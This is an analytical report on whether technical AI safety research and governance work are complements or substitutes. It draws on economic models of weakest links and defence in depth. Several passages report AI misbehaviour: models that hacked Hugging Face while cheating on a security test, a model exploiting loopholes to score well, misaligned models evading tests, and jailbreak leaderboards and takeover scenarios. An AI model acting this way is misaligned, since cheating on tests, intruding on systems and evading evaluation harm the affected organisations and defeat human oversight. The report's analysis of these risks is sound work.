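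In the mixed case, the inputs can be substitutes when risk reduction is measured in percentage points and complements when it is measured as a proportion of the risk. If w is 0.4, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 as before, raising p to 0.6 lowers the risk by 5.6 percentage points. If q is 0.3 instead, the same increase lowers it by only 5.4 points, so the inputs are substitutes on this measure. But the initial risk is also lower when q is 0.3, so the proportional reduction is larger, at 9.8% rather than 9.3%, which makes the inputs complements.

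A funder who wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe should measure reductions in risk in percentage points. If a catastrophe is equally bad however likely it was, the expected harm is proportional to its probability. Cutting the risk from 40% to 20% prevents a catastrophe in 20 cases out of 100, while cutting it from 0.4% to 0.2% prevents one in only one case out of 500, although both halve the risk. A funder can still use log risk to choose the best single grant to make next, because the grant that lowers log risk the most also lowers the risk the most. But log risk can be misleading when the funder wants to know whether a grant is worth its price, or whether another funder's spending has made it more valuable.

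### The O-ring theory

The case where safety needs every success has a well-known counterpart in economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his production function after the part that malfunctioned when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. A product requires n tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. If s is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task on average, expected output (leaving out capital) is

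output = n × B × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where B is the output per worker when everyone does their task perfectly. Workers make mistakes independently. The formula also doesn't allow a firm to make up for poor quality with greater numbers, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

Kremer uses the formula to show that if skill in two bottleneck tasks falls by half, output falls by 75%. The reward for greater skill in all the other tasks also falls by 75%, so workers in those tasks have less reason to train, and output falls further. Similarly, if AI safety needs both technical work and governance, and good researchers choose the field where they expect to make the most difference, weak governance would drive some of them away from technical safety work.

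The positive cross effect also determines who should work together. In Kremer's model, competition leads firms to match highly skilled workers with each other. Imagine two AI companies, two technical teams with a 90% and a 50% chance of success, and two governance teams with the same chances. If safety needs both successes, putting the two strong teams in one company and the two weak ones in the other makes 1.06 companies safe on average, against 0.9 if each company gets one strong team and one weak one. Kremer mentions the opposite case too, in which a second pilot serves as a backup and it is best to pair the strongest with the weakest. If either success is enough, the mixed pairs make 1.9 companies safe on average, and the matched pairs 1.74. (Adding up safe companies makes sense only if each company's failure is a separate harm.)

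In a variant with successive stages, a later mistake destroys more finished work, so the most skilled workers belong at the end of the process. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands himself after his assistants had done the rest. The decision to release an AI model also comes late, and a careless release can waste years of safety research.

A plan with many steps is not necessarily hopeless, because the number of steps depends partly on how one divides the work. Kremer notes that one can describe a waiter as doing one task with 97% success or three tasks with about 99% each. Likewise, anyone who divides governance work into drafting, passing and enforcing a law has to give each step a higher chance of success than the whole. Kremer supports his theory with facts about wages and firms, but grants that each may have other causes. These facts are not evidence about AI,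 but his formula shows what follows if safety depends on every task.

Suppose a unit of money raises either input's probability of success by the same amount. If safety needs both to succeed, the funder should first bring the weaker input up to the level of the stronger, then divide the remaining money equally. If either is enough, the funder should put everything into the stronger input until it is certain to succeed. This is hard to do in practice because the last few percentage points of certainty usually cost far more than the first.

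### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, take these diminishing returns into account. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. Extinction requires a failure of all three, so its probability is

c × g × e

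where c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past the response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. This is a parallel system, since any layer that holds is enough.

The three researchers advise comparing proportional changes. Halving c, g or e halves the risk of extinction, while the effect of lowering c by 0.1 depends on the other two. A funder should therefore ask which of the three can be halved the most times. A layer that almost always fails may be a poor choice, because cutting its failure rate from nearly 100% to 50% can be very hard. For instance, if a large asteroid hit the Earth, hardly any response could keep the damage from becoming global, so the researchers would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. The same reasoning explains the earlier example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Raising p by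 0.1 cuts the chance of technical failure by a fifth, while raising q by 0.1 cuts the chance of governance failure by only an eighth.

With a large enough budget, they recommend spending substantially on all three layers, because each becomes harder to improve once the cheapest measures are in place. This is consistent with the finding that the inputs are substitutes when either is enough. Suppose technical and governance work each fail 80% of the time, so the risk that both fail is 64%. The first grant to either one halves its chance of failure, and a second grant to the same one cuts what remains by a quarter. Two grants for technical work would reduce the risk to 24%, but one for each would reduce it to 16%, so it is better to fund both. They are still substitutes, because a governance grant removes only 16 points of risk after a technical grant, instead of 32 without one.

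Technical research and laws can both help with prevention, so the layers do not correspond to the two kinds of work. Within the prevention layer, the two may depend on each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between layers, though they mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. Their formula therefore supports a broad range of defences, but it doesn't show that technical and governance work are substitutes.

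### Failures with a common cause

Everything so far has assumed that technical and governance work fail independently, except the formula c × g × e, where each probability is conditional on the failures before it. If a safeguard fails 10% of the time, ten independent ones all fail once in ten billion cases. Dung and Mai contrast this with ten safeguards whose failures coincide perfectly. The chance that all ten fail is then still 10%, so nine of them add no protection.

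For the two inputs, let d be the amount by which the probability that both succeed exceeds pq. Then P is pq + d if safety needs both successes, and p + q − pq − d if either is enough. A tendency to succeed and fail together therefore raises P when both are needed and lowers it when either is enough. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this dependence is strongest when governance succeeds only if technical work does. P is then 0.2, the lower of the two probabilities, if safety needs both, and 0.5, the higher, if either is enough. Perfect dependence thus turns the product into a minimum, as in the Leontief form, and the parallel system into the best-shot form, where the highest single contribution sets the output.

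Dependence between failures matters most when each input is fairly reliable. Suppose that each input fails 10% of the time and that either is enough. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1%. If half of each input's failures come from a single cause that disables both, the risk is 5.3%. Removing that cause would cut the risk to about 0.3%, while making technical work otherwise perfect would cut it only to 5%. Birnbaum's measure in its usual form would not capture this, because it treats the system's reliability as a function of the inputs' separate reliabilities. Rausand warns that the measure is not usable when failures have a common cause.

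Technical AI safety work and governance could plausibly fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many ways of failing, though with notable differences. They didn't include governance in the comparison, and they think approaches that different from the seven are promising additions. But two of the conditions they list could also weaken governance. A sudden jump in capabilities would leave both researchers and legislators short of time, and the commercial pressure that makes developers unwilling to accept a safety tax could also make governments unwilling to impose one.

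Technical failure could also make governance more likely to succeed, because governments might be more willing to restrict the technology if researchers failed visibly and said so. Anthropic wants developers to share what they learn from warning signs, partly so that governments can respond with full knowledge of the risk. In the example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, governance that succeeded only when technical work had failed would raise P from 0.6 to 0.7 if either is enough, but would lower P to zero if safety needs both.

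The same essay calls for "largely-independent lines of defense" but says that their independence may not last. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes the tests is also selecting for models that can evade them, and some misaligned models might deliberately try to do so. The author expects about half a dozen good tests to be enough for early systems, but does not guarantee it.

When either safeguard is enough, a funder should be willing to accept a less reliable one if it fails for different reasons, as Dung and Mai recommend for alignment research. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding another that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%, while adding one that fails half the time, but independently, lowers it to 5%. Working on the common cause of the failures may be even better. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions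 that weaken many defences at once, such as a regional war that makes international cooperation harder. They leave open whether reducing these factors is more effective than reducing particular risks.

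## The least careful developer or country

So far this report has treated each kind of work as a single quantity, as if one organisation did all the research and another did all the governance. In reality several companies in several countries build advanced AI, and some take more care than others. When people say that AI safety is only as strong as its weakest link, they may mean that it depends on the scarcer kind of work, as in the Leontief form, or that it depends on the least careful developer or country. Someone can believe either claim without the other. For example, a country where research and regulation are substitutes might make up for weak research with strict regulation, and still suffer a catastrophe that began in a country with neither strong research nor strict regulation. As before, "weakest link" here refers to developers and countries.

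### Three ways to combine contributions

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for the supply of a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people, companies or countries, the total supply is

- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ under summation;
- min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) under the weakest-link rule;
- max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) under the best-shot rule.

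Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, retell Hirshleifer's example of a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a family gains nothing by building its own stretch higher than that. The best-shot model fits research in which the greatest effort achieves a breakthrough for everyone.

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out who would make the effort under each rule if everyone followed their own interest. He was thinking of the programmers and administrators who keep computer systems secure. In his model, agent i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and so chooses xᵢ to maximise

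vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

F combines everyone's efforts by one of the three rules. P is the probability that the system works, and it rises more and more slowly as F increases.

Suppose the chance of safety, P, is 1 − e^(−F) and there are two AI developers. Developer A values safety (v) at 10 and developer B at 2, and each pays a cost (c) of 1 per unit of effort. Each developer adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit, which happens when e^(−F) equals c/v. Acting alone, A would stop at 2.3 units, where the chance of safety is 90%, and B would stop at 0.69 units, where it is 50%. The last column of the table gives the chance of safety if the two chose their efforts to maximise their joint payoff.

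| Rule | Effort by A | Effort by B | Chance of safety | Chance if they maximised their joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2.3 | 0 | 90% | 92% |
| Weakest link | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 83% |
| Best shot | 2.3 | 0 | 90% | 92% |

Under summation and best shot, B relies entirely on A, which already provides more safety than B would choose to provide itself. Under the weakest-link rule, B's preferences determine the overall level of safety. A is willing to do more, but its extra effort would not raise that level.

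The large gap in the weakest-link row comes from the difference between the two developers. Varian shows that identical agents reach the best level of effort under the weakest-link rule, however many there are. Under summation, ten identical developers who each valued safety at 10 would reach only 90%, while the best level would be 99%. The main problem under summation is therefore free riding, while under the weakest-link rule it is that someone cares less than the rest.

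Even the 50% is optimistic, because any equal pair of efforts between 0 and 0.69 is stable. Neither developer gains by being the only one to do more. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest of these levels, since everyone prefers it, but Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, point out that experiments have not supported this assumption. Varian finds that the problem goes away if one agent moves first and the other can see what it did. A public commitment by A could therefore raise B's effort to 0.69, but no further.

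To get more effort from B, somebody has to change what B stands to lose. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a developer pays damages only if its effort fell below a set standard. Strict liability, under which one developer compensates the other after any failure, is not enough. The compensated developer loses nothing when the system fails, so it has no reason to take care, and the weakest-link rule requires care from both. In the example, the best standard is 1.79 units, and B would rather meet it than risk paying for A's loss of 10 on top of its own loss of 2. Courts may be unable to collect damages after an AI catastrophe, so a regulator would probably have to enforce the standard in advance.

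AI developers may resemble B more than A. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefits go to society at large. In the model, vᵢ includes only what the developer itself would lose.

### Discovery and adoption

A safety discovery can be a best-shot good. If one team finds and publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving people, every developer can use it. But each developer has to adopt it separately, and a single developer who doesn't may be enough for a catastrophe. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, describes a similar contrast between other global problems. One country could defend the Earth against asteroids and would probably want to, while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons requires many countries to hold back.

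Putting discovery and adoption together gives

Y = K × min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where K is the available knowledge, measured by how far the risk would fall if every developer made full use of the best known methods, and aᵢ is developer i's adoption of those methods, from 0 to 1. If research is purely best-shot, K is the highest result that any research group has achieved.

Suppose that K is 6 percentage points and that three developers have adoption levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 (again an illustration). The risk falls by 1.8 points. Research that raised K to 7 would lower the risk by another 0.3 points, and governance work that raised the lowest adoption level to 0.4 would lower it by another 0.6. Doing both would lower it by another 1.0, slightly more than the sum, so knowledge and the lowest adoption level are complements. The marginal value of governance work also depends on which developer it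 reaches, since persuading one of the careful developers to go from 0.9 to 1 would not lower the risk at all.

Treaties often fail to bind the countries that most need to change. Arce and Sandler describe the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required European countries to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. Most of the signatories had already made the cut or were close to it, and the United Kingdom, whose circumstances were very different, did not sign. An AI treaty of this kind could cover most of the world's developers without raising the lowest level of adoption.

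*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the idea that knowledge and adoption multiply. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. But those incidents were much smaller than a catastrophe, and the same methods might not work on more capable systems, so K could still be low for those systems.

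Research is also not always purely best-shot. A company may keep a discovery secret, and a second-best result can still be valuable. Arce and Sandler call a good better-shot when the largest contribution matters most but smaller ones still help. Their example is the polio vaccine, because Salk's and Sabin's versions were both useful. Even a pure best-shot good may be undersupplied, since whoever provides it stops when their own benefit no longer covers the cost. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international safety project in which countries would pool money, computing power and researchers and publish what they learned about safety.

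### The number of developers

Now suppose that each developer is either careful or careless, and that one careless developer is enough for a catastrophe. If each is careful with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are careful is

0.95ⁿ

If each developer is independently careful with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them are careful is 0.86 for three developers and 0.60 for ten. For ten developers to be as safe as one, each would have to be careful with probability 0.995. Varian reaches a similar result from incentives. If developers differ in how much safety costs them, a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs, and under the weakest-link rule that developer's level of safety determines everyone's.

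Adding research groups, by contrast, makes a discovery more likely. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. It would therefore be best to have many groups doing safety research and few companies building the most dangerous systems. Universities and nonprofits can increase the number of safety research groups without building such systems themselves.

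Developers' failures may also have a common cause, because developers copy each other's practices. If they were all careful or all careless together, the chance of safety would be 0.95 whether there were three developers or ten.

### Whether one failure is enough

A careless developer may not cause a catastrophe, because others may contain the damage. If only one careless developer in five causes one, the chance of safety rises from 0.86 to 0.97 with three developers and from 0.60 to 0.90 with ten. Adding developers still lowers the chance of safety, but by much less.

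A serious failure has already occurred, and it stopped well short of catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The attack combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. The incident is good evidence that one failure does not always cause a catastrophe, but we can infer little from it about whether people could contain a system much better at hacking than they are.

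Developers also differ in how capable their AI systems are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. A firm well behind the leader can therefore race at full speed without adding to the risk. But if the leader pauses, the other firm will eventually overtake it and push the frontier forward, so a lasting slowdown requires restraint from both. This suggests applying the weakest-link rule only to developers at the frontier or those that could soon reach it. The game leaves out the harm people might do with older systems, and a trailing developer could matter a great deal there.

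Arce and Sandler say that pure weakest-link goods are uncommon among the problems countries face together, and that a softer "weaker-link" form is often more realistic. In this form, the smallest contribution still has the largest marginal value, followed by the second smallest, but larger contributions also add some value. In one of their examples, one unit from one country gives everybody a benefit of 2. A second unit raises the benefit to 3 if it comes from the same country, or to 4 if it comes from another. Cornes and Hartley derive weaker-link forms from the CES formula by using different people's contributions as its inputs. The weakest-link rule is the limiting case of this formula.

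The chance that every developer is careful follows a weaker-link model. If three developers are careful with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, raising the lowest by 0.05 adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of safety, while raising one of the others by the same amount adds 2.4. A funder should still start with the least careful developer if the costs are equal. But if that developer is very hard to influence, working with the others is a reasonable second choice, whereas under a strict minimum it would not improve safety.

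The softer form brings back free riding. In another of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute up to two units at a cost of 2 per unit. Both would do well if each contributed two units, but either could then drop one unit, saving 2 and losing only 1.5 in benefits. In the stable outcome, one country contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing, which is worse for both. Under the strict weakest-link rule, a careful country at least has no reason to do less than its neighbour.

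### Evidence from the AI Security Leaderboard

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives some direct evidence of how unevenly developers adopt safety methods. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how well their safeguards prevent people from using them for chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past such safeguards, and FAR.AI calls it universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. FAR.AI measures security by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its own tools. The table uses figures from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

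| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Breaking Grok cost $58, while breaking either of the two strongest models would cost at least $14,200, which is over 240 times as much, and possibly much more. For cyberattacks alone, breaking Grok cost $24. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so the whole industry's security depends heavily on the weakest models available. If so, doubling the cost of breaking Claude would do little to stop someone who could get the same help from Grok for $58.

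FAR.AI also reports that every weakness it found involves a known type of attack that other developers already defend against. This fits the combined formula, since the knowledge exists but only some developers have adopted it. However, FAR.AI built its attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, so it was likely to find weaknesses with known remedies. It also left out some more complex attacks, and the test did not measure how well even the two strongest models would resist a new method.

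A model that is 240 times cheaper to break is not 240 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. An attacker would also need materials, skill and time, and FAR.AI says it did not assess how useful the answers would be to a real attacker. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that gives the most weight to what an attacker gains over the alternatives. By that standard, an easily broken model matters little if it offers nothing that people can't get elsewhere, and strong safeguards remain valuable on any model that can do more than its less secure rivals.

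The leaderboard also doesn't identify a single least careful developer. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, but it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a later comparison by the company Gray Swan, in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well in 62.8% of cases, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, ranked first for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and none of the four models FAR.AI tested was open-weight. The weakest link may therefore be a different developer for each hazard, and governance work aimed only at the company with the worst reputation could miss several of these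 developers.

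## Models in which strength on one side makes up for weakness on the other

Careless developers are easier to influence if they lose little by using safe methods. A company that would lose a tenth of its performance might accept the loss to protect its reputation, while one that would lose nine tenths would probably need to be forced. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored this idea in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an Arbital essay that probably dates from the mid-2010s. He thinks that controlling AI takes progress on both the technical and the social side, but that strength on one can compensate for weakness on the other. His "social" solutions are roughly what this report calls governance work.

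### Christiano's efficiency gap

Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build with available technology. He calls it safe if it does what its users would want, so that they keep control of most of the money or influence it gains. If researchers could build systems that were both, that would deal with the most serious risks, however badly society coordinated.

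He measures efficiency by comparing costs, so a safe system that costs twice as much as the best unsafe one is 50% efficient. Safety is the share of the output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going to whatever other goals the system pursues. In the simplest version, the user receives efficiency multiplied by safety. A completely safe system with 70% efficiency would give the user 0.7, and a completely efficient system with 80% safety would give 0.8. A user who cared only about their own return would choose the unsafe system, and 0.2 of its output would go to ends the user did not choose.

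When unsafe systems are more efficient, resources invested in them grow faster, and everyone else gradually loses influence. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's economy would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. The lower figure is based on average economic growth and the higher on the return on other investments. If 1% of resources went into unsafe systems, their share after ten years would be 23% or 91%, respectively. Christiano doesn't do the same calculation for a small gap, but his figures imply ordinary growth of about 4% or 8% a year. At those rates, if safe systems were 90% as efficient as unsafe ones, the unsafe systems' 1% share would still be less than 1.1% after a decade.

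A ban that kept all resources out of unsafe systems would work however large the gap. But a large gap gives people more reason to break the ban and leaves less time to set it up, and even a few violations could be disastrous. Christiano considers three kinds of social solution: cooperation among researchers, international restrictions on unsafe AI, and a single careful project so far ahead of its rivals that it can use inefficient systems without losing its lead. He is sceptical of most of these, particularly the draconian measures that a very large gap would require.

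If the gap were modest, regulation in the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough without an international agreement. Christiano also expects researchers to prefer projects they think benefit humanity, which would make unsafe projects slightly harder to run and improve the best safe systems. Overall, he thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one.

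The table puts made-up probabilities on these judgements. The middle column is for coordination about as strong as Christiano expects, and the last is for much stronger coordination that could often cope with a tenfold gap.

| Efficiency of the best safe systems | Chance of avoiding catastrophe with ordinary coordination | Chance with much stronger coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
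| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary coordination, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency from 0.001% to 1% adds only two percentage points, while a ninefold improvement from 10% to 90% adds 70. Christiano therefore thinks most of the value comes from a "good" technical solution rather than one that is merely "not terrible". He also thinks researchers don't need to focus on reaching 100%, since society would probably manage with 90%. The table gives less support to this second view, because going from 90% to 100% adds another 20 points. Stopping at 90% makes sense only if the last 10% is very hard to achieve or society is almost certain to handle the gap.

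With stronger coordination, raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% adds 35 points instead of 70, but raising it from 1% to 10% adds 50 points instead of 7. In this example, technical work and governance are substitutes if safe systems are already 10% efficient and complements if they are only 1% efficient.

Christiano can tolerate small gaps because, in his model, people lose influence in proportion to the resources that unsafe systems control, so the loss is small if those systems control 1% of the economy. If a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, as under the weakest-link rule, 1% would be far too much, and even a 10% saving might tempt somebody to use one. Christiano accepts that many unsafe systems may not fit his simple model, and he warns against relying on conclusions that are very sensitive to it.

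Christiano also considers a scenario he thinks is unlikely, in which AI goes from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within days or weeks. The first developer might then be able to take over the world before anyone caught up. If an efficient system needed one week to do this, a safe system with a tenth of the efficiency would need ten, which would still be soon enough unless a rival was close behind. In that case, the most valuable technical progress would be raising the safe system's relative efficiency from 0.001% to 10%.

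He later described the choice in terms of the safety tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, he distinguishes between reducing the tax, by making AI systems easier to align, and getting developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate.

### The three pillars

The first pillar in LintzA's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022) is technical alignment. The second is deployment decisions, meaning whether the organisations that could release an AGI recognise the danger and hold back unsafe systems. The third is coordination between those organisations, so that competition doesn't push them into a release. The last two pillars are mostly governance work, although deciding whether a system is safe enough to release is partly a technical question. LintzA assumes that releasing an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone.

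LintzA illustrates the model with a success threshold of 100 points. Humanity could reach it with 33, 33 and 34 points from the three pillars, or with 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. If this were the whole model, a point from one pillar could always replace a point from another.

But LintzA adds that success generally takes at least a minimal amount of progress on every pillar, since even a cheap and easy alignment method is no use until the leading developers adopt it. If A, D and C are the scores for alignment, deployment decisions and coordination, the conditions for success are

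A + D + C ≥ 100, with A, D and C each at least m

LintzA doesn't give a value for m, though the example with 90 points implies that it is no higher than 5. If m is 5, scores of 95, 5 and 0 would end in failure even though they add up to 100, because points on the other pillars can't make up for one that is below its minimum.

The model also differs from simple addition because progress on one pillar can make points on another easier to gain. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to read an AI's mind, which LintzA values at 60 points for alignment. Anyone using the method could tell whether a system was aligned, so spreading knowledge of it could add another 60 points for deployment decisions with little extra effort. The points are still interchangeable, but a funder pays for work rather than points, and the same governance grant might add 2 points before the discovery and 20 after it.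 The two kinds of work would then be complements, unless the total was already so high that extra points hardly mattered.

One of LintzA's scenarios is meant to show that very good deployment decisions can make up for poor research. The United States and China both understand the danger, and each holds back an AGI that could destroy the world. The stalemate lasts fifty years, until people learn to emulate human minds on computers and the emulated minds solve the alignment problem. Good decisions prevent a catastrophe in the meantime, but no one can safely release an AGI until the technical solution arrives.

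Readers of the post suggested several changes. One preferred two pillars, reducing the safety tax and paying it, and counted LintzA's second and third pillars as payment. Another asked what would happen if people could control the first generation or two of AGI without fully aligning it. The ability to detect and fight power-seeking systems, cybersecurity, and sharing information about incidents would then matter too. A third pointed out that on Christiano's more gradual view of AI development, humanity needs its 100 points only by the time it builds the first system able to take over. Earlier systems could help with each pillar, do damage that makes success harder, or delay that point by making a takeover more difficult. LintzA agreed that this threshold could be an interesting addition to the model.

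LintzA expected that the model might break down under closer scrutiny, mainly because the pillars are so interconnected. LintzA also wondered whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything. The points work best as a way to explore what follows if the two kinds of work are interchangeable.

### What an uncertain bar implies

Nobody knows how many points success requires. Let T and G be the points from technical and governance work, leaving out the minimum on each pillar. If F(x) is the probability that the bar is no higher than x, the chance of success is

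P = F(T + G)

The marginal value of either input is F′(T + G), roughly the probability that the next point will be decisive. The cross effect is the second derivative, F″(T + G), which is positive when each further point is more likely to be decisive than the one before and negative when each is less likely.

Suppose our uncertainty about the bar is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 (these figures, like the others in this model, are illustrative). With a total of 60 points, the chance of success is 0.02. Adding 20 points to one input raises it by 0.14, and adding 20 points to each raises it by 0.48, more than twice as much. If the total is already 100, the same additions raise the chance by 0.34 and 0.48, so the second 20 points add much less than the first. Therefore, even though a point from either input adds the same amount to the total, the inputs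 are complements when the total is well below 100 and substitutes when it is 100 or more.

The change from complements to substitutes happens exactly at 100 only for very small additions. The effects of two grants of 20 points each add up if the total starts at 80, because the first grant takes it to 100, the second takes it to 120, and each raises the chance of success by 0.34. From any lower starting total, the two grants are complements.

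The earlier result that perfect substitutes always have a negative cross effect assumed diminishing returns to the total, so it doesn't apply below the centre of the curve, where F has increasing returns. Returns increase there because the first points leave the total well short of any likely bar and later ones bring it within reach. The mixture of cases where both inputs are needed and cases where either is enough could also have a cross effect of either sign, but there the sign depended on the weights on the two cases.

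The strength of the effect depends on how uncertain we are about the bar. The next table starts from 60 points and adds two 20-point grants, one for each kind of work. The bar is still centred on 100.

| Standard deviation of the bar | Chance of success at the start | Added by the first grant | Added by the second grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
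| 80 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the first row, we are fairly sure that the bar is close to 100, so the first grant is almost useless without the second. In the last row, the bar could be almost anywhere, and the effects of the grants are nearly additive. That row also includes about a one in ten chance that the bar is below zero, in which case humanity would succeed without doing any work.

The distribution may also have more than one peak. Someone might expect alignment to be either quite easy or extremely hard, with the bar near 40 or near 160 points and unlikely to be in between. The two kinds of work would then be complements up to about 40 points, substitutes from there to 100, complements again until about 160, and substitutes after that. A funder who passed the first peak without success would have reason to start pairing technical and governance grants again.

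### Carlsmith's safety range and capability frontier

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at Anthropic, gives an argument for treating the bar as uncertain. Carlsmith separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, from the "competence profile", the range of problems our civilisation would manage to handle. People can improve their competence but can't control how hard the problem is. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the sum, over all possible problems, of each problem's probability times the chance of handling it. If hardness and competence could be measured on a single scale, this would be P = F(T + G), with competence as the total number of points, T + G. Carlsmith sometimes makes this simplification, but he warns that a strategy that works well on one kind of problem, such as focusing heavily on understanding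 the insides of models, may do much worse on another.

He then explains what competence consists of. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or released so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range, and three "security factors" contribute to this: safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where the dangers are, and capability restraint stops a developer from going beyond the range.

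Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely, but the explorers have only a weak torch to find it with. The lamp stands for safety progress and the torch for risk evaluation. Restraint is the explorers' ability to wait until the lamp has melted the slime in their path.

Suppose we could measure capability in units, and a developer with a safety range of 50 was about to build a system at 60. Extending the range by ten units or holding the system back by ten would prevent the danger, as would four units of one and six of the other. At any one moment, then, safety progress and restraint can substitute for each other, as points do in the three pillars.

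Risk evaluation works differently because evaluation and restraint are complements, at least when both are scarce. If the evaluators wrongly put the limit of the range at 65, a developer who meant to stay within it would still build the system at 60. If nobody intended to stop, even a perfect evaluation would make little difference. However, a developer can partly make up for poor evaluation by being more cautious. If errors in measuring the limit follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of ten units, a developer who wants to be about 98% sure of staying within the range has to stop 20 units below the measured limit. If better tests halve the standard deviation, ten units are enough.

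Technical safety work includes both safety progress and much of risk evaluation, and in this model restraint affects their value in opposite ways. More restraint makes it less urgent to extend the safety range through safety progress, but makes it more useful to learn where that range ends through risk evaluation.

Safety progress and restraint are also interchangeable only for avoiding catastrophe. Carlsmith distinguishes "victory", in which people avoid losing control and still get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, from "costly non-failure", in which they avoid losing control but give up some of those benefits. Permanent restraint could achieve only costly non-failure. A funder who cares only about the probability of catastrophe would value the two outcomes equally, while one who also values the benefits would pay more for safety progress.

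Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard. In a later essay in the series, where he says he isn't speaking for Anthropic, he writes that people who reject restraint while admitting that survival might require it are in effect planning to die if it does. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could help significantly. But he disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up on technical progress and work almost entirely on restraint, because he thinks learning to make AI safe is well worth the effort even if alignment is difficult.

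Carlsmith is also less pessimistic than Christiano about one obstacle to international restraint, which is that an AI race is often compared to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if the other does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the countries share influence over the future. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, it adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 to your country and sole control of the future is worth 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5 on average, so holding back together is better as long as a shared future is worth more than about 0.56.

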